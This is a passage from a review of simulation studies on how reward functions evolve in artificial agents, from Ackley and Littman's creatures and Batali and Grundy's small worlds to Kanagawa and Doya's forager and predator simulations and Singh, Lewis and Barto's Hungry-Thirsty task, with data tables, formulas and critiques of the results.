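Ackley and Littman reported no confidence intervals or significance tests for their survival comparison, and they omitted settings, which made the comparison hard to repeat. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo therefore published their reconstruction as open-source code and ran 4,000 trials for each strategy, using the same set of starting conditions for every strategy. A trial ended when every creature was dead or after 2,000 steps. In the averages below, a population still alive at that point counts as having lasted 2,000 steps.

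| Strategy | Mean survival in steps | Trials reaching 2,000 steps |
|---|---:|---:|
| Neural, evolution and learning | 1,075 | 12% |
| Neural, learning alone | 1,015 | 9% |
| Neural, fixed random weights | 905 | 3% |
| Neural, evolution alone | 837 | 2% |
| Random walking | 864 | 3% |
| Rule-based, evolution and learning | 1,277 | 23% |
| Rule-based, learning alone | 1,149 | 14% |
| Rule-based, evolution alone | 1,013 | 6% |

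As in the original experiment, neural networks that only learned outlasted those that only evolved. Evolution alone came last of the eight strategies. It did worse than even random walking, and their 95% confidence intervals don't overlap. One possible reason, which the trials didn't test, is that creatures descended from a few early breeders share faults, while a population of unrelated random networks is more varied and more likely to include a survivor.

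Adding evolution shortened survival from 905 steps to 837 for creatures that couldn't learn, but lengthened it by 61 steps for those that could. Creatures that don't learn make no use of their evaluation networks, so only their evolved actions could have affected their survival. The gain among learners may therefore come from better goals, or from starting actions that are easier to improve. The experiment had no group that inherited evaluation networks but began life with random actions, which would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

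The rule-based creatures had two rules in place of each network. The first rule has a condition and a set of preferred moves, and the second takes over to the extent that the first rule's condition fails. Conditions can be partly met, so learning can adjust them gradually. Rule-based creatures that both evolved and learned outlasted their neural counterparts by 202 steps on average, with a confidence interval from 180 to 223. Even rule-based creatures that only learned outlasted neural creatures that did both, by 74 steps.

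Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo conclude that the way a policy represents behaviour can matter more to survival than adding evolution. But it is unclear how much of the effect came from the policy, because they gave the evaluation network the same rule-based form, so these creatures also had a different kind of reward function.

### Why random goals teach useful behaviour

Part of the explanation is probably that health and energy are among the evaluation network's inputs. Batali and Grundy (1996) objected in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* that this makes evaluation fairly simple. When a creature bumps into a wall, its surroundings look much the same afterwards, so the main change is a drop in health. If random weights are as often positive as negative, half of all unevolved evaluation networks give health a positive weight. Creatures with such a network learn to turn away from walls, even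 though evolution has not prepared them to do so. Likewise, half of unevolved networks give energy a positive weight, which favours eating.

The other half learn harmful behavior, but many of them die early. A creature that learns to walk into walls can be dead after ten collisions. Even without inheritance, these deaths keep removing creatures with harmful goals from the population. The length of a trial depends on how long the last survivor lives, so a few creatures that happen to have helpful goals can make a trial long even if many others have harmful ones.

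Evolution also had little time to improve on these random goals. Two thousand steps is only six times as long as a constantly moving creature can live on a full store of energy. The median population with both evolution and learning went extinct after 888 steps.

The 2,000-step cap matters most for the effects that made the original experiment famous. Ackley and Littman described these effects in runs of more than three million steps, at least 1,500 times as long as the new trials, and Kelly reports that their most successful individuals lived for 25,000 steps. The change from conserved goals to conserved actions and the shielding of bad goals both take many generations. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo set the cap because of their hardware and leave these effects to future work. Their trials confirm that learning helps a population through its first 2,000 steps, but they do not confirm that goals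 evolve first and are later replaced by inborn behaviour.

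## How accurately do evolved rewards track fitness?

Batali and Grundy's agents had no equivalent of the health and energy inputs that made evaluation fairly simple for Ackley and Littman's creatures. Every state of Batali and Grundy's simulated worlds had a known fitness value, so they could also measure how closely the evolved rewards matched those values.

They call whatever an animal uses to evaluate its own actions a motivation system, and argue that part of it must be inborn. An animal that learns needs a way to judge whether a change in its behaviour is an improvement. If it learned that judgement too, it would need another evaluation to guide that learning, and the regress ends only at an evaluation the animal did not learn.

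### Three small worlds

Each world has 16 states and four actions. An agent receives the number of the current state as four binary digits (state 6 is 0110), and its action network chooses an action. Its evaluation network, which Batali and Grundy call a reinforcement network, then rates the resulting state between 0 and 1. A rating above 0.5 counts as success and anything else as failure. The learning rule is Ackley and Littman's, except that the reward depends on the new state's rating rather than on the change in rating.

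Every state has a fitness of −1, 0 or +1, which the agents never receive. The worlds differ in how states, actions and fitness fit together:

- In small-world, the states form a ring, and each action moves the agent one, two or three states forward. States 0, 4, 8 and 12 have a fitness of +1, the states just after them have −1, and the rest have 0.
- In mod-inc, the four actions move the agent zero, one, two or three states forward, and the fitness values repeat in the order −1, 0, +1.
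- In count-flip, each action flips one of the four digits. A state with exactly two 1s has a fitness of +1, one with fewer has 0, and one with more has −1.

An agent goes through all 16 states in every round, and a learner lives for 100 or 500 rounds. Its fitness is an average over its whole life, so early mistakes lower it. The 60 agents in a population reproduce according to their fitness. Offspring inherit the weights their parents were born with, usually with small random changes. Batali and Grundy ran each condition ten times.

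### Where learning pays

An agent that can't learn has to inherit the right action for every state. If the agent can learn, evolution can supply the knowledge of which states are good, and the agent can learn which actions lead to them. Batali and Grundy argue that this split helps only if the two parts are easier than the whole, and they measured the difficulty of each.

The score for judging states is the difference in fitness between two states divided by the number of binary digits in which they differ, averaged over every pair of states. It is low when similar-looking states have similar fitness, so that a network can generalise from one to another. The score for predicting moves is based on the number of digits that differ between the states an agent can reach from the same starting point. The score for choosing actions is based on how the fitness of those reachable states compares,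 and it is high when a wrong choice matters. The table shows these scores, the mean fitness at generation 200, and the level at which the correlation between reward and fitness settled among the learners.

| | count-flip | mod-inc | small-world |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Difficulty of judging states | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Difficulty of predicting moves | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.76 |
| Difficulty of choosing actions | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.73 |
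| Fitness without learning | 0.685 | 0.447 | 0.441 |
| Fitness with 100 rounds | 0.598 | 0.461 | 0.576 |
| Fitness with 500 rounds | 0.627 | 0.499 | 0.632 |
| Correlation of reward with fitness | about 0.25 | about 0.4 | about 0.7 |

Learning clearly helped only in small-world. In mod-inc it made no significant difference, and in count-flip 100 rounds of learning did slight harm. (The fitness figures can't be plain averages of the state values, because even a perfect agent in count-flip would average only 7/16, or 0.44. Presumably Batali and Grundy rescaled them, so comparisons within a world are safer than comparisons between worlds.)

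Their explanation fits count-flip well, since choosing actions there is easy enough for evolution to do directly, but it fits mod-inc less well. Judging states is 0.58 times as hard as choosing actions in small-world and 0.65 times as hard in mod-inc. For predicting moves, the figures are 1.04 and 1.07. These ratios are nearly the same in the two worlds, so small-world stands out because judging and predicting are easier there in absolute terms. Three worlds are too few to tell which comparison matters.

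The agent's design matters too. Batali and Grundy built a second kind of agent that predicts the rating each action will lead to and tends to pick the action with the highest prediction. In small-world, these agents reached 0.536 without learning, 0.517 with 100 rounds of learning and 0.545 with 500. They gained no significant benefit from learning, even in the world that suited learning best.

### From learned to inborn

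In small-world, the roles of learning and inheritance also changed over the generations. Agents in the first generation did not improve at all during life, because their rewards were random. By generation 20, they improved with practice. Performance at birth then rose as well, and in one run of the predicting agents, generation 400 performed better before any learning than generation 20 did after 100 rounds of learning. This is genetic assimilation, and here it took place while the rewards themselves were evolving.

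To separate the effects of learning and inborn behaviour, Batali and Grundy also ran agents that inherited evaluation networks as before but were born with new random action weights and had 100 rounds to learn. Among agents of the first kind, the rewards became about as accurate as before, but fitness was significantly lower in all three worlds. Much of the learners' earlier success had therefore come from inborn behaviour.

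The predicting agents suffered even more without inherited action weights, but they evolved more accurate rewards than they did with those weights. In the normal 100-round runs, the correlation had barely risen above zero in two of the worlds. Selection kept the rewards accurate only when agents had no inborn skill to rely on, as one would expect from the shielding of bad goals that Ackley and Littman described.

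### A reward with three mistakes

Batali and Grundy print the complete ratings of one learner from generation 200 in small-world:

| States | Fitness | Rating by the evaluation network |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0, 4, 8, 12 | +1 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
| 2, 10, 14 | 0 | 0.75 to 1.00 |
| 3, 6, 7, 11, 15 | 0 | 0.15 or less |
| 1, 5, 9, 13 | −1 | 0.26 or less |

The network separates the best states from the worst without error, but it rates three neutral states almost as highly as the best. With this reward, the agent's usual choices improved over 100 rounds. At birth, they led to a state of fitness +1 from five of the 16 states and to a state of fitness −1 from four. After the 100 rounds, they led to +1 from ten states and to −1 from none.

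Overrating a state can help the agent. From state 12, two of the four actions lead to state 13, which has a fitness of −1, and the other two lead to states 14 and 15, which have a fitness of 0. If the network rated only states with a fitness of +1 highly, every move from state 12 would count as a failure, and the agent would keep trying all four actions, including the two harmful ones. Because the network overrates state 14, the agent learns to go there and avoid state 13. It also learns to go from state 0 to 2 instead of 1, and from state 8 to 10 instead of 9.

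Batali and Grundy conclude that a distorted reward has advantages over an accurate one because it can keep agents out of harmful states and encode a strategy for acting. They add that it can lead agents to visit fewer states and so learn those better. This last benefit is hard to reconcile with their procedure, which presents all 16 states in every round, whatever the agent does.

### How much of this depends on the set-up?

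The learning rule treats every rating as a yes or a no, which limits how well a reward can match three levels of fitness. If an evaluation network rates each state either 1 or 0, its correlation with fitness in small-world can't exceed 0.82. The network in the table reaches 0.71, so the two-level format accounts for more than half of its shortfall from a perfect correlation. The benefit in state 12 also depends on this format, because a learner that could tell a neutral result from a bad one would avoid state 13 without overrating state 14.

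But the learning rule only partly explains these errors. The predicting agents learn from a graded rating, so a middling value for state 14 would be enough to make it preferable to state 13. Yet the only evaluation network that Batali and Grundy print for a predicting agent has the same three errors, rating states 2, 10 and 14 between 0.90 and 1.00.

The distortion may have a simpler cause in how the states are numbered. In small-world, all the best states have even numbers and all the worst have odd ones, so the last binary digit is enough to tell them apart. Both printed networks rate every even state highly except state 6, and rate every odd state low. A network that used only the last digit would have a correlation with fitness of 0.707, about where the populations levelled off. Evolution may have found this shortcut early and then gained little by refining it. In that case, the distortion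 was an easy approximation that did not do much harm, and its usefulness in state 12 was partly luck.

Overrating three states also had drawbacks. After learning, states 7 and 11 were the only ones from which the agent could have reached a fitness of +1 but usually didn't. It went from 7 to 10 and from 11 to 14, and states 10 and 14 are both overrated. Its reward rated them as highly as the best states, so the agent gained no extra reward by looking further.

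A rough calculation can compare the distorted reward's drawbacks with its benefits. Suppose a learner settles on any rewarded action with equal probability and acts at random where no action brings a reward. The fitness of its next states, summed over all 16 starting states, can be at most 12. The accurate reward, given only for the four best states, leads to a total of 10.5, and the distorted reward leads to about 8.6. Now suppose that inborn tendencies always tip the learner towards the better of two rewarded moves. The distorted reward then leads to 11.75. The accurate reward still leads to 10.5, because constant punishment gradually removes any inborn preference in the states where every move counts as a failure.

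The distorted reward beats the accurate one only when paired with good inborn behaviour. Batali and Grundy's results establish that selection can produce rewards that are inaccurate but good enough to learn from. It is much less certain whether the inaccuracy itself was an advantage. To settle that, they would have needed to compare a population that evolves its own reward with one given an accurate reward fixed by the experimenter, and they did not run that comparison.

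The small worlds also limit the result because every action has its full effect on fitness immediately, so a reward never has to encourage a step whose benefit comes later. Batali and Grundy call any generalisation from three such simple worlds provisional.

### Rewards that make up for the learner's errors

A third kind of agent provides better evidence that errors in a reward can be useful. This agent learns a world model that predicts the state each action will lead to. The evaluation network rates the predicted states, and the agent tends to choose the action with the highest-rated one.

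The models' error rose slightly over the generations while the agents' fitness improved, even though the agents train the models on what actually happens. In one evolved agent, the model almost always predicted a 1 as the first binary digit, and learning didn't correct this. It therefore confused state 0 with state 8, state 1 with state 9 and so on. This did no harm because the two states in each pair have the same fitness, and it meant the evaluation network only had to rate states 8 to 15. The network rated nearly all the lower states close to zero, even states 0 and 4, which are among the best, but the agent never used those ratings. The agent's reward therefore looks less accurate when measured over all 16 states than it was in use.

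Batali and Grundy trace this to the early generations, when the evaluation networks were still poor. An accurate model brought no advantage then, and selection favoured models whose errors happened to work with the poor ratings. Later evaluation networks had to work with those models, so each part adapted to the other's errors.

Korb and Brumley (2015), in *The Evolution of Utility, Or Why Is Sex Fun?*, discuss a general theory of this kind, which they take from the economists Samuelson and Swinkels. An agent can perform an action or refrain from it. The first choice leads to offspring with probability $p$ and the second with probability $q$, but the agent estimates these as $p'$ and $q'$. It also has an inherited liking $y$ for the action, and it acts if $p' - q' + y > 0$. Its decisions match the ideal ones if

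$$y = (p - q) - (p' - q')$$

so the liking should exactly offset the agent's error. If the action succeeds 15% of the time and the alternative 20%, and the agent estimates 16% and 20%, then $y$ should be −0.01. An agent with perfect estimates needs no liking at all. In this model the agents already value offspring, which makes the liking a correction to an accurate goal. Batali and Grundy's agents have only the evolved reward.

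Samuelson and Swinkels concluded that likings and fitness should be unrelated. Korb and Brumley accept their formula but reject this conclusion, because the relation depends on whether agents tend to overrate or underrate the better action. In their simulations with fixed estimates, the correlation between liking and fitness was tiny, at −0.0125 in one setting, 0.0120 in another and near zero in a third. Their stronger evidence is that when likings evolved before the ability to predict, a positive relation always appeared, and later improvements in prediction did not remove it. Most of the rewards that evolved in Batali and Grundy's worlds also correlated positively with fitness.

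### Networks that teach themselves

Stefano Nolfi and Domenico Parisi had found a similar mismatch with signals that carry more information than a reward. In their auto-teaching networks (1993), the evolved signal specifies what the agent's outputs should have been, whereas a reward only rates the result. As Robinson and Bullinaria describe the design in *Neuroevolution of Auto-Teaching Architectures*, an agent searches a grid for food, sensing the direction and distance of the nearest item. One set of network outputs moves the agent. A second set uses the same inputs and fixed, inherited weights to produce a target for each movement output. After every step, the network adjusts its movement weights to bring the movement outputs closer to their targets.

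These agents found more food than agents with fixed, evolved weights. The reason isn't obvious, since a network that can produce the right targets could also act on them directly. Nolfi and Parisi tested this in 1997 with robots searching for an invisible target in an arena whose walls were sometimes dark and sometimes bright. Nolfi and Floreano report that robots that acted directly on their teaching outputs did significantly worse than robots that learned from them. The learning robots performed worse than robots evolved without learning at the start of life, but better by the end. The food-seeking networks of 1993 had also started out worse.

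The teaching weights worked only with the movement weights they had evolved with. When Nolfi and Parisi gave robots random movement weights at birth, performance stayed low throughout life, even though the outputs moved steadily closer to their targets. When they randomised the teaching weights instead, learning destroyed whatever skill the robots had been born with. Neither set of weights encoded good behaviour in a form that a different learner could use.

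Nolfi and Parisi (1994), in *Good teaching inputs do not correspond to desired responses*, give a reason why targets should differ from the desired behaviour. A target changes the network's output, which changes how the agent moves and therefore what it experiences next and can learn from. The evolved targets were a compromise between correcting the output and producing useful experiences. When the targets could change during learning, at first they mainly led the agent to useful experiences, and later they corrected its output. This is a stronger case for useful distortion than state 12, because it doesn't depend on a yes-or-no signal and because these agents' behaviour does determine what they encounter.

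The benefit of self-teaching is less certain than the explanation. Williams and Bounds, also in 1993, found that on a similar task simple networks without hidden units outperformed more complex self-teaching ones. Robinson and Bullinaria later tested self-teaching in a world where food grows only in summer, so agents have to bury some of it for the winter. Agents that could sense the season and their own energy did equally well with or without self-teaching. Without these senses, fixed networks survived for about 410 days and self-teaching ones for about 450, because the self-teaching networks switched once in their lives from burying food to eating it. With a separately evolved learning rate for every weight, agents could switch repeatedly and regularly reached the limit of 5,000 days.

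An evolved teaching signal may also be reliable only for as long as selection has tested it. In *Robustness in the long run*, Godzik, Schoenauer and Sebag evolved self-teaching robots on a version of the 1997 task, measuring fitness over ten trials, and then let the best robots keep learning for 1,000 trials. On average, these robots hit the walls in about 400 of the trials. The most reliable one hit them in 142, and another began to crash immediately after the tenth trial. Selection had favoured signals that produced good behaviour for ten trials, regardless of how those signals changed the weights afterwards. Godzik and colleagues could not fully reproduce the original results even within the first ten trials, because the scores varied so much with the starting positions.

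### How accurate does the signal need to be?

Peter Todd and Geoffrey Miller (1991) asked how good an internal signal must be before learning from it evolves. Their simulated creatures live under water, where food and poison float past. *Evolving Self-taught Neural Networks* (2019) describes the task as deciding what to eat without feedback on whether the choice was good. Colour reliably distinguishes food from poison for each creature, but red means food for some and poison for others, so evolution can't build in a preference for the right colour. A second sense means the same thing for every creature in every generation but is often wrong. A creature can use this sense to learn which colour goes with food, through a rule that strengthens connections between units that are active together.

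Todd and Miller varied the accuracy of this second sense and counted the generations until the creatures evolved the ability to learn colours. Their abstract in *From Animals to Animats*, a conference volume edited by Meyer and Wilson, reports a U-shaped curve, with learning evolving fastest at intermediate accuracy. At that level, learning is both worthwhile and possible. A creature with a perfect second sense can rely on it and gains nothing by learning colours. When the sense is no better than chance, knowing the colours would be very valuable, but the creature has no way to learn them.

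Batali and Grundy cite this curve as showing how the use of an internal reinforcement relates to its accuracy. However, Todd and Miller set the signal's accuracy themselves, and evolution determined only whether the creatures learned from it, so the signal was not an evolved reward.

The second sense in the experiment also makes errors, but if they are independent, they cancel out over many encounters, so a poor signal can still teach accurate behaviour. For example, if the sense is right 75% of the time, a creature that goes by the majority of 21 encounters will match the colours correctly more than 99% of the time. By contrast, an evaluation network that overrates state 14 makes the same mistake on every visit, so more experience only reinforces the agent's tendency to go there.

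## What do simulated foragers evolve to find rewarding?

The states in Batali and Grundy's worlds are only numbers, so a reward that evolves there isn't a liking for anything in particular. Foraging simulations contain food, neighbours and predators, so researchers can see what evolution makes attractive. But odd behaviour can come from the way an animal learns as well as from what it finds rewarding, and a simulation of bumblebees shows how easy it is to confuse the two.

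### Bees with a fixed reward

In *Evolution of Reinforcement Learning in Uncertain Environments*, Niv, Joel and colleagues (2002) evolved the learning rule of simulated bees but fixed nectar as the reward.

A bee descends over a patch of blue and yellow flowers. At each step it either keeps its course or turns in a random direction, depending on how much of its view is blue, yellow or bare ground. It lands, drinks any nectar it finds and starts again, 100 times in a life. Its fitness is the average amount of nectar per landing. A single output $P$ controls the flight:

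$$P = R + \sum_i W_i X_i + \sum_j W_j\,\Delta X_j$$

Here $R$ is the nectar, which is zero during flight, $X$ is the share of the view that each colour fills, and $\Delta X$ is the change in that share since the last step. The higher $P$ is, the more likely the bee is to keep its course. When the bee lands on a flower that fills its view, the view goes blank, so $\Delta X$ for that colour is −1. In the networks that evolved, $P$ then equals $R - W$, the nectar the bee gets minus the nectar it expected.

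Learning changes the colour weights by $\Delta W = \eta(AXP + BX + CP + D)$, where $X$ now stands for whichever input the weight multiplies. The genome has 28 genes. Fifteen determine the network at birth, including which connections exist. The other 13 set the learning rate $\eta$, separate values of $A$, $B$, $C$ and $D$ for each of the two groups of colour inputs, and four switches that can limit learning to certain moments, such as when nectar arrives. The weight on nectar is always 1.

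In each generation, one randomly chosen flower colour always held 0.7 microlitres of nectar. The other held 1 microlitre in a fifth of its flowers and nothing in the rest. The colours swapped roles partway through each bee's life, so an inborn preference for one of them was no use. Learning evolved in five of ten runs. It required eight genes to take the right values at almost the same time, and bees with six or seven of them right did no better than bees with none, much as in Hinton and Nowlan's model.

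Niv and colleagues then gave the evolved bees a choice between flowers that always held 0.5 microlitres of nectar and flowers that held 1 microlitre half the time. The averages are equal, but the bees preferred the constant flowers. Real bumblebees do the same, and in one experiment they made about 85% of their visits to the constant flowers. The usual explanation is that twice the nectar is less than twice as rewarding. The simulated bees' reward was exactly proportional to the nectar, so their preference must have another cause.

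The bees are cautious because they learn fast. The evolved learning rate was about 0.8, so a bee that expects 0.5 from a variable flower and finds it empty lowers its estimate to 0.1. It then goes to the constant flowers and learns nothing more about the variable ones. If it does try another variable flower and finds it full, its estimate jumps to 0.82. But it then keeps visiting variable flowers, and the next empty one lowers the estimate to 0.16. Low estimates therefore last longer than high ones. Niv and colleagues prove that a simplified version of the rule leads to caution at any learning rate above zero, and to more caution at higher rates. Bees that evolved with two constant flowers, one better than the other, were cautious too.

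Fast learning also explains why the bees did not always choose the better colour. When full flowers of both colours held 1 microlitre, but one colour was full 80% of the time and the other 40%, the bees divided their visits roughly two to one. Exact two-to-one matching gives an average of 0.67 microlitres per visit, compared with 0.8 for visiting only the better colour.

Anyone who inferred these bees' reward from their choices would wrongly conclude that they valued certainty. The experiment can't show that evolution would make nectar rewarding, because the nectar reward was built in. The closest evidence is that a gene for connecting or disconnecting the nectar signal was switched on in every successful network.

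### Letting births and deaths select the reward

Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*, let the reward itself evolve. Their agents are discs in a walled two-dimensional world with simulated physics. Each has two motors, senses what lies ahead of it, and eats by touching food with its front. It is born with a random action network and learns by proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement learning method, which here updates the network every 1,024 steps. What it inherits is a reward function with two weights:

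$$r = w_{\text{food}}\,n + 0.01\,w_{\text{act}}\,|a|$$

In this formula, $n$ is the number of food items eaten in the current step and $|a|$ is the strength of the motor output. The weights start near zero and are limited to between −10 and 10. Each birth adds random changes to them, mostly small but occasionally large. Kanagawa and Doya expected a positive weight for food and a negative one for movement, corresponding to the pleasure of eating and to fatigue.

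A meal adds one unit of energy, which lasts 1,000 steps at rest or about 300 at full power. An agent with energy $e$ and age $t$ has a chance $h$ of dying and a chance $b$ of reproducing at each step:

$$h = \frac{0.01}{1+50\exp(0.2e)} + 2\times10^{-7}\exp(4\times10^{-6}\,t), \qquad b = \frac{4\times10^{-4}}{1+\exp(-0.1e)}$$

A young agent with no energy has a chance of about one in 5,000 of dying at each step. With 20 units of energy, the chance is about one in 260,000. The same rise in energy raises the chance of giving birth from one in 5,000 to one in 2,800. Ageing matters only after several hundred thousand steps. A parent gives 40% of its energy to its child, and the birth fails if there is no free space nearby. Fitness therefore depends on survival and reproduction within the simulation, as in Ackley and Littman's world.

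(The 2024 paper prints these formulas differently. Its version of $b$ falls as energy rises, contrary to its own description, and its version of $h$ would kill an agent with 20 units in about 200 steps on average. The energy term above is the one in the 2025 paper.)

### Food and movement

In the baseline world, food grew back in random places, and each of five runs lasted about ten million steps, or 300 to 400 generations. The food weight became positive in all five, mostly above 4. The movement weight became strongly positive in two runs and slightly negative in three.

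The size of a weight is weak evidence of selection, because Kanagawa and Doya show that mutation alone eventually pushes weights towards the limits. The signs are more informative, since five positive food weights would occur by chance only once in 32 times. The signs of the movement weights split two to three, which looks like chance, but mutation alone doesn't explain why the sizes are lopsided. Agents can apparently survive with a strong liking for movement but not with a strong dislike of it, presumably because an agent that avoids moving starves.

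The liking for movement is still surprising because movement uses energy. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that it gets newborns moving before they have found any food. The agents' short lives support this, since the average agent lived 6,310 steps, enough for only six learning updates, and ate about once every 1,000 steps. It learned little from food but got reward from movement at every step, so the movement weight acted as a shaping reward. The movement reward could become a distraction later. If full power counts as 1 in the formula, an agent with both weights at 10 gets 100 units of reward for 1,000 steps at full power and only 10 for a meal. Kanagawa and Doya propose letting the reward or the learning settings change as an agent grows up.

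They also varied how much space the same food supply had to cover and where the food appeared:

| World | Average lifetime in steps | Food eaten per step | Evolved food weight | Evolved movement weight |
|---|---:|---:|---|---|
| Small area | 120,668 | 0.0045 | Slightly positive | No clear direction |
| Food around the centre | 74,318 | 0.0039 | Little change | Little change |
| Baseline | 6,310 | 0.0010 | Mostly above 4 | Strongly positive or slightly negative |
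| Moving food patch | 6,794 | 0.00096 | Similar to baseline | Mostly negative |
| Large area | 5,718 | 0.0008 | Positive | Either sign, slightly lower than baseline |

Rewards hardly evolved where food was plentiful. Kanagawa and Doya attribute this to food being so easy to find that the weights made little difference. Another possible reason is that agents in the small area lived about 19 times as long as in the baseline, so the same number of steps covered far fewer generations. Comparing the worlds after equal numbers of generations would separate the two explanations.

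The moving food patch shifted to another corner after every 1,000 items eaten. Agents in this environment ate about as much as in the baseline, but the movement weight was mostly negative in all five runs. Kanagawa and Doya argue that random wandering is less effective when food is clustered, so agents depend more on learning and evolve rewards that favor saving energy.

All these results come from a world tuned to keep populations alive. Three of ten populations died out when agents used 50% more energy at rest, and nine of ten died out when they used twice as much.

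### Poor food, poison and useless coins

Two other worlds each had a second kind of food that agents could tell apart from the first. In one, the second food gave only 0.2 units of energy, and its reward weight varied from strongly negative to positive. A dislike of this poor food may help agents concentrate on better food. In the other, the second food was a poison that took energy away (the paper gives both 0.4 and 0.6 units), but its weight was positive in most runs. Kanagawa and Doya conclude that the main reward, for normal food, leads evolution while the lesser ones are free to vary. Short lives probably contribute to this variation. If agents in these worlds also had time for only about six updates, many died before a liking for poison could change their behaviour much.

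A harmful liking did disappear in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025), where reward weights change between generations according to the mother's experience rather than at random. Each mother compares the reward she has collected from each source with an inherited expectation for her age. If she has collected more than expected, her child gets a higher weight for that source, and if less, a lower one. This makes inheritance partly Lamarckian.

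Bailey started with a reward of 0.3 for collecting useless coins, then steadily increased the supply of coins. All 40 populations that learned under a fixed reward died out because they spent too much time on coins. When mothers could adjust the weights and other genes stayed fixed, 18 of 22 populations survived, and the coin weight fell to about 0.03 or 0.04. Heavy collectors passed on a stronger liking for coins, but they had fewer young, so the average liking fell.

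When coins supplied energy and made reproduction more likely, their reward weight rose to the maximum of 1, and the weight for eating fell from 0.3 to 0.13 or less. When coins were mildly poisonous, their weight fell to about 0.01 and nine of 12 populations survived. A stronger poison killed all 12 populations before the reward had adjusted enough. Unlike in ordinary evolution of rewards, all the agents share one action network that learns from everyone's experience, so an agent's inherited reward weights influence the behaviour of the whole population, not just its own.

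### Fear and company

Kanagawa and Doya (2025), in *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, added predators that also inherit and evolve their rewards. Up to 450 prey and 50 predators live in the same space, and both see only the 120 degrees in front of them. A predator eats by touching a prey with its mouth and gains 60% of the prey's energy. The reward now has two more terms:

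$$r = w_{\text{food}}\,n + 0.01\,w_{\text{act}}|a| + 0.1\,w_{\text{prey}}\,s_{\text{prey}} + 0.1\,w_{\text{pred}}\,s_{\text{pred}}$$

For predators, $n$ counts the prey they catch. The value $s_{\text{prey}}$ measures how close the nearest visible prey is, from 0 when none is in sight to 1 at contact, and $s_{\text{pred}}$ measures the same for the nearest visible predator. A prey with a negative $w_{\text{pred}}$ has something like fear, because it is punished for seeing a predator. The new terms reward closeness at every step, just as the corridor's third reward did for standing beside the food. With both weights at 10, touching another prey for ten steps gives a prey as much reward as a meal.

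In the default setting, the food weight rose close to 10 in both species. Movement became rewarding for prey and punishing for predators, which use about ten times as much energy and rarely eat. Prey also evolved a strong liking for other prey and formed groups, and those with a stronger liking were less likely to end up as food. (This is a reward for being near others, not for helping them.)

Their response to predators was less predictable. Some lineages evolved fear, but more evolved a liking for predators. Kanagawa and Doya observed prey following close behind a predator, where it couldn't see them. Predators caught these prey less often overall, though more often from the front. Prey had the most offspring when $w_{\text{pred}}$ was either around 6 or close to −10, so following and fleeing both seem to work better than a mild response. These are correlations within evolved populations,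 so they don't prove that the weights caused the difference in offspring. Selection for fear was probably weak, since predators ate only about 1% of the prey.

In the default setting, lineages with fear almost always had a liking for other prey as well, and many descended from lineages that liked both. Kanagawa and Doya infer that the social reward has to evolve before fear can. Their other settings show that this order isn't general:

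| Predators | Average number of prey | Liking for other prey | Fear of predators |
|---|---:|---|---|
| Small mouth | 308 | Rare | In a minority |
| Medium mouth (default) | 276 | Common | In a minority |
| Large mouth | 263 | Common | In a majority |
| Rewards that don't evolve | 319 | Rare | In a majority |

Predators whose rewards stay near zero never learn to hunt well. Prey facing these predators evolved fear directly, along with a dislike of other prey. Prey were attracted to each other only in the two settings with the fewest prey. Kanagawa and Doya explain the small-mouth result by crowding, since births fail where there is no room, and crowding could also explain the result with poor hunters. It is a much weaker explanation for their finding that food became punishing for prey in the small-mouth setting.

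Chance also affects which rewards evolve. The appendix to the revised paper describes runs that differed only in their random numbers. Liking for predators was more common in two of them, and fear was more common in two others. In one run with large mouths, the predators died out after two million steps, just after the prey population collapsed. These predators had high rewards for seeing and catching prey, and Kanagawa and Doya take their extinction as a sign that very greedy predators can't last. As with the creatures whose genes Ackley edited, a trait that helps an individual may endanger its population.

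In the last experiment, stationary pits replaced the predators. Falling into one took 50 units of energy, usually enough to kill, and pits caused more than 80% of deaths. Agents still evolved to find the sight of a pit rewarding, and those that liked pits more had more offspring. The rest of the population crowded into the safe areas, so uneaten food built up around the pits. The number of deaths a hazard causes is a poor guide to whether agents will evolve to fear it, and here their liking for pits probably added to the deaths.

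### Which drives recur?

Simulated foragers most consistently evolve a liking for food. This liking emerged from near zero in almost every world where food was scarce, and the small-mouth setting was the reported exception. But in Bailey's simulation, the reward for eating fell once coins supplied energy, which suggests that evolution favours whatever source of energy is easiest to use. Whether movement was rewarded or penalised varied between identical runs, between species, and with how food was distributed.

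The rewards for company and danger depend even more on the details. Eating raises energy directly, whereas the sight of a predator or a pit is only a clue to what may happen next. A predator ahead can mean danger, but following one can be safe, and a pit can signal both death and food. The reward formula gives each sight a single weight, so an agent can't evolve to fear a predator that faces it while liking one that faces away. The agent can learn to act differently in the two cases, but the reward for seeing the predator stays the same. Some of these mixed results may therefore arise because the experimenters allowed only a few rewards to evolve.

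## Can a searched-for reward teach better than the task's own score?

Batali and Grundy never compared their evolved rewards with an accurate reward fixed by the experimenter. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) made that kind of comparison in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, testing thousands of rewards against rewards for fitness alone. They described rewards in evolutionary terms, but they tried every candidate on a grid of values rather than breeding a population. Their results therefore show which rewards selection would favour, but not how quickly evolution would find them.

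### Food that requires water

The Hungry-Thirsty task takes place on a 6 × 6 grid divided into four rooms by walls with gaps. One corner always has food and another always has water, and these corners differ between environments. The agent can move in four directions, though moves sometimes fail. It can also drink, and it can eat when it isn't thirsty. A meal stops its hunger for one step. After a drink, thirst returns with a probability of 0.1 at each step, so a drink lasts ten steps on average.

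Fitness is the number of steps, out of a lifetime of 75,000, on which the agent isn't hungry. Drinking doesn't directly increase it. The walk from the water to the food takes at least five steps, so the agent has at most about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of arriving before it is thirsty again.

The agent uses Q-learning and senses its position, its hunger and its thirst. The reward function could depend only on hunger and thirst, so each candidate was a list of four numbers between −1 and 1. Singh and colleagues tested 3,240 such lists. They tried several learning rates and amounts of random exploration with each one and kept the best result, which makes it less likely that a reward lost only because the learner's settings didn't suit it. The best reward was:

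| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hungry | −0.05 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry | 1.0 | 0.5 |

The agent is hungry most of the time, so the first row has the most influence. It makes each step without thirst worth 0.04 more than a step with it, which comes to about 0.4 per drink, a little less than an ordinary meal. (The higher reward for being thirsty straight after a meal probably matters little, because that combination is rare.)

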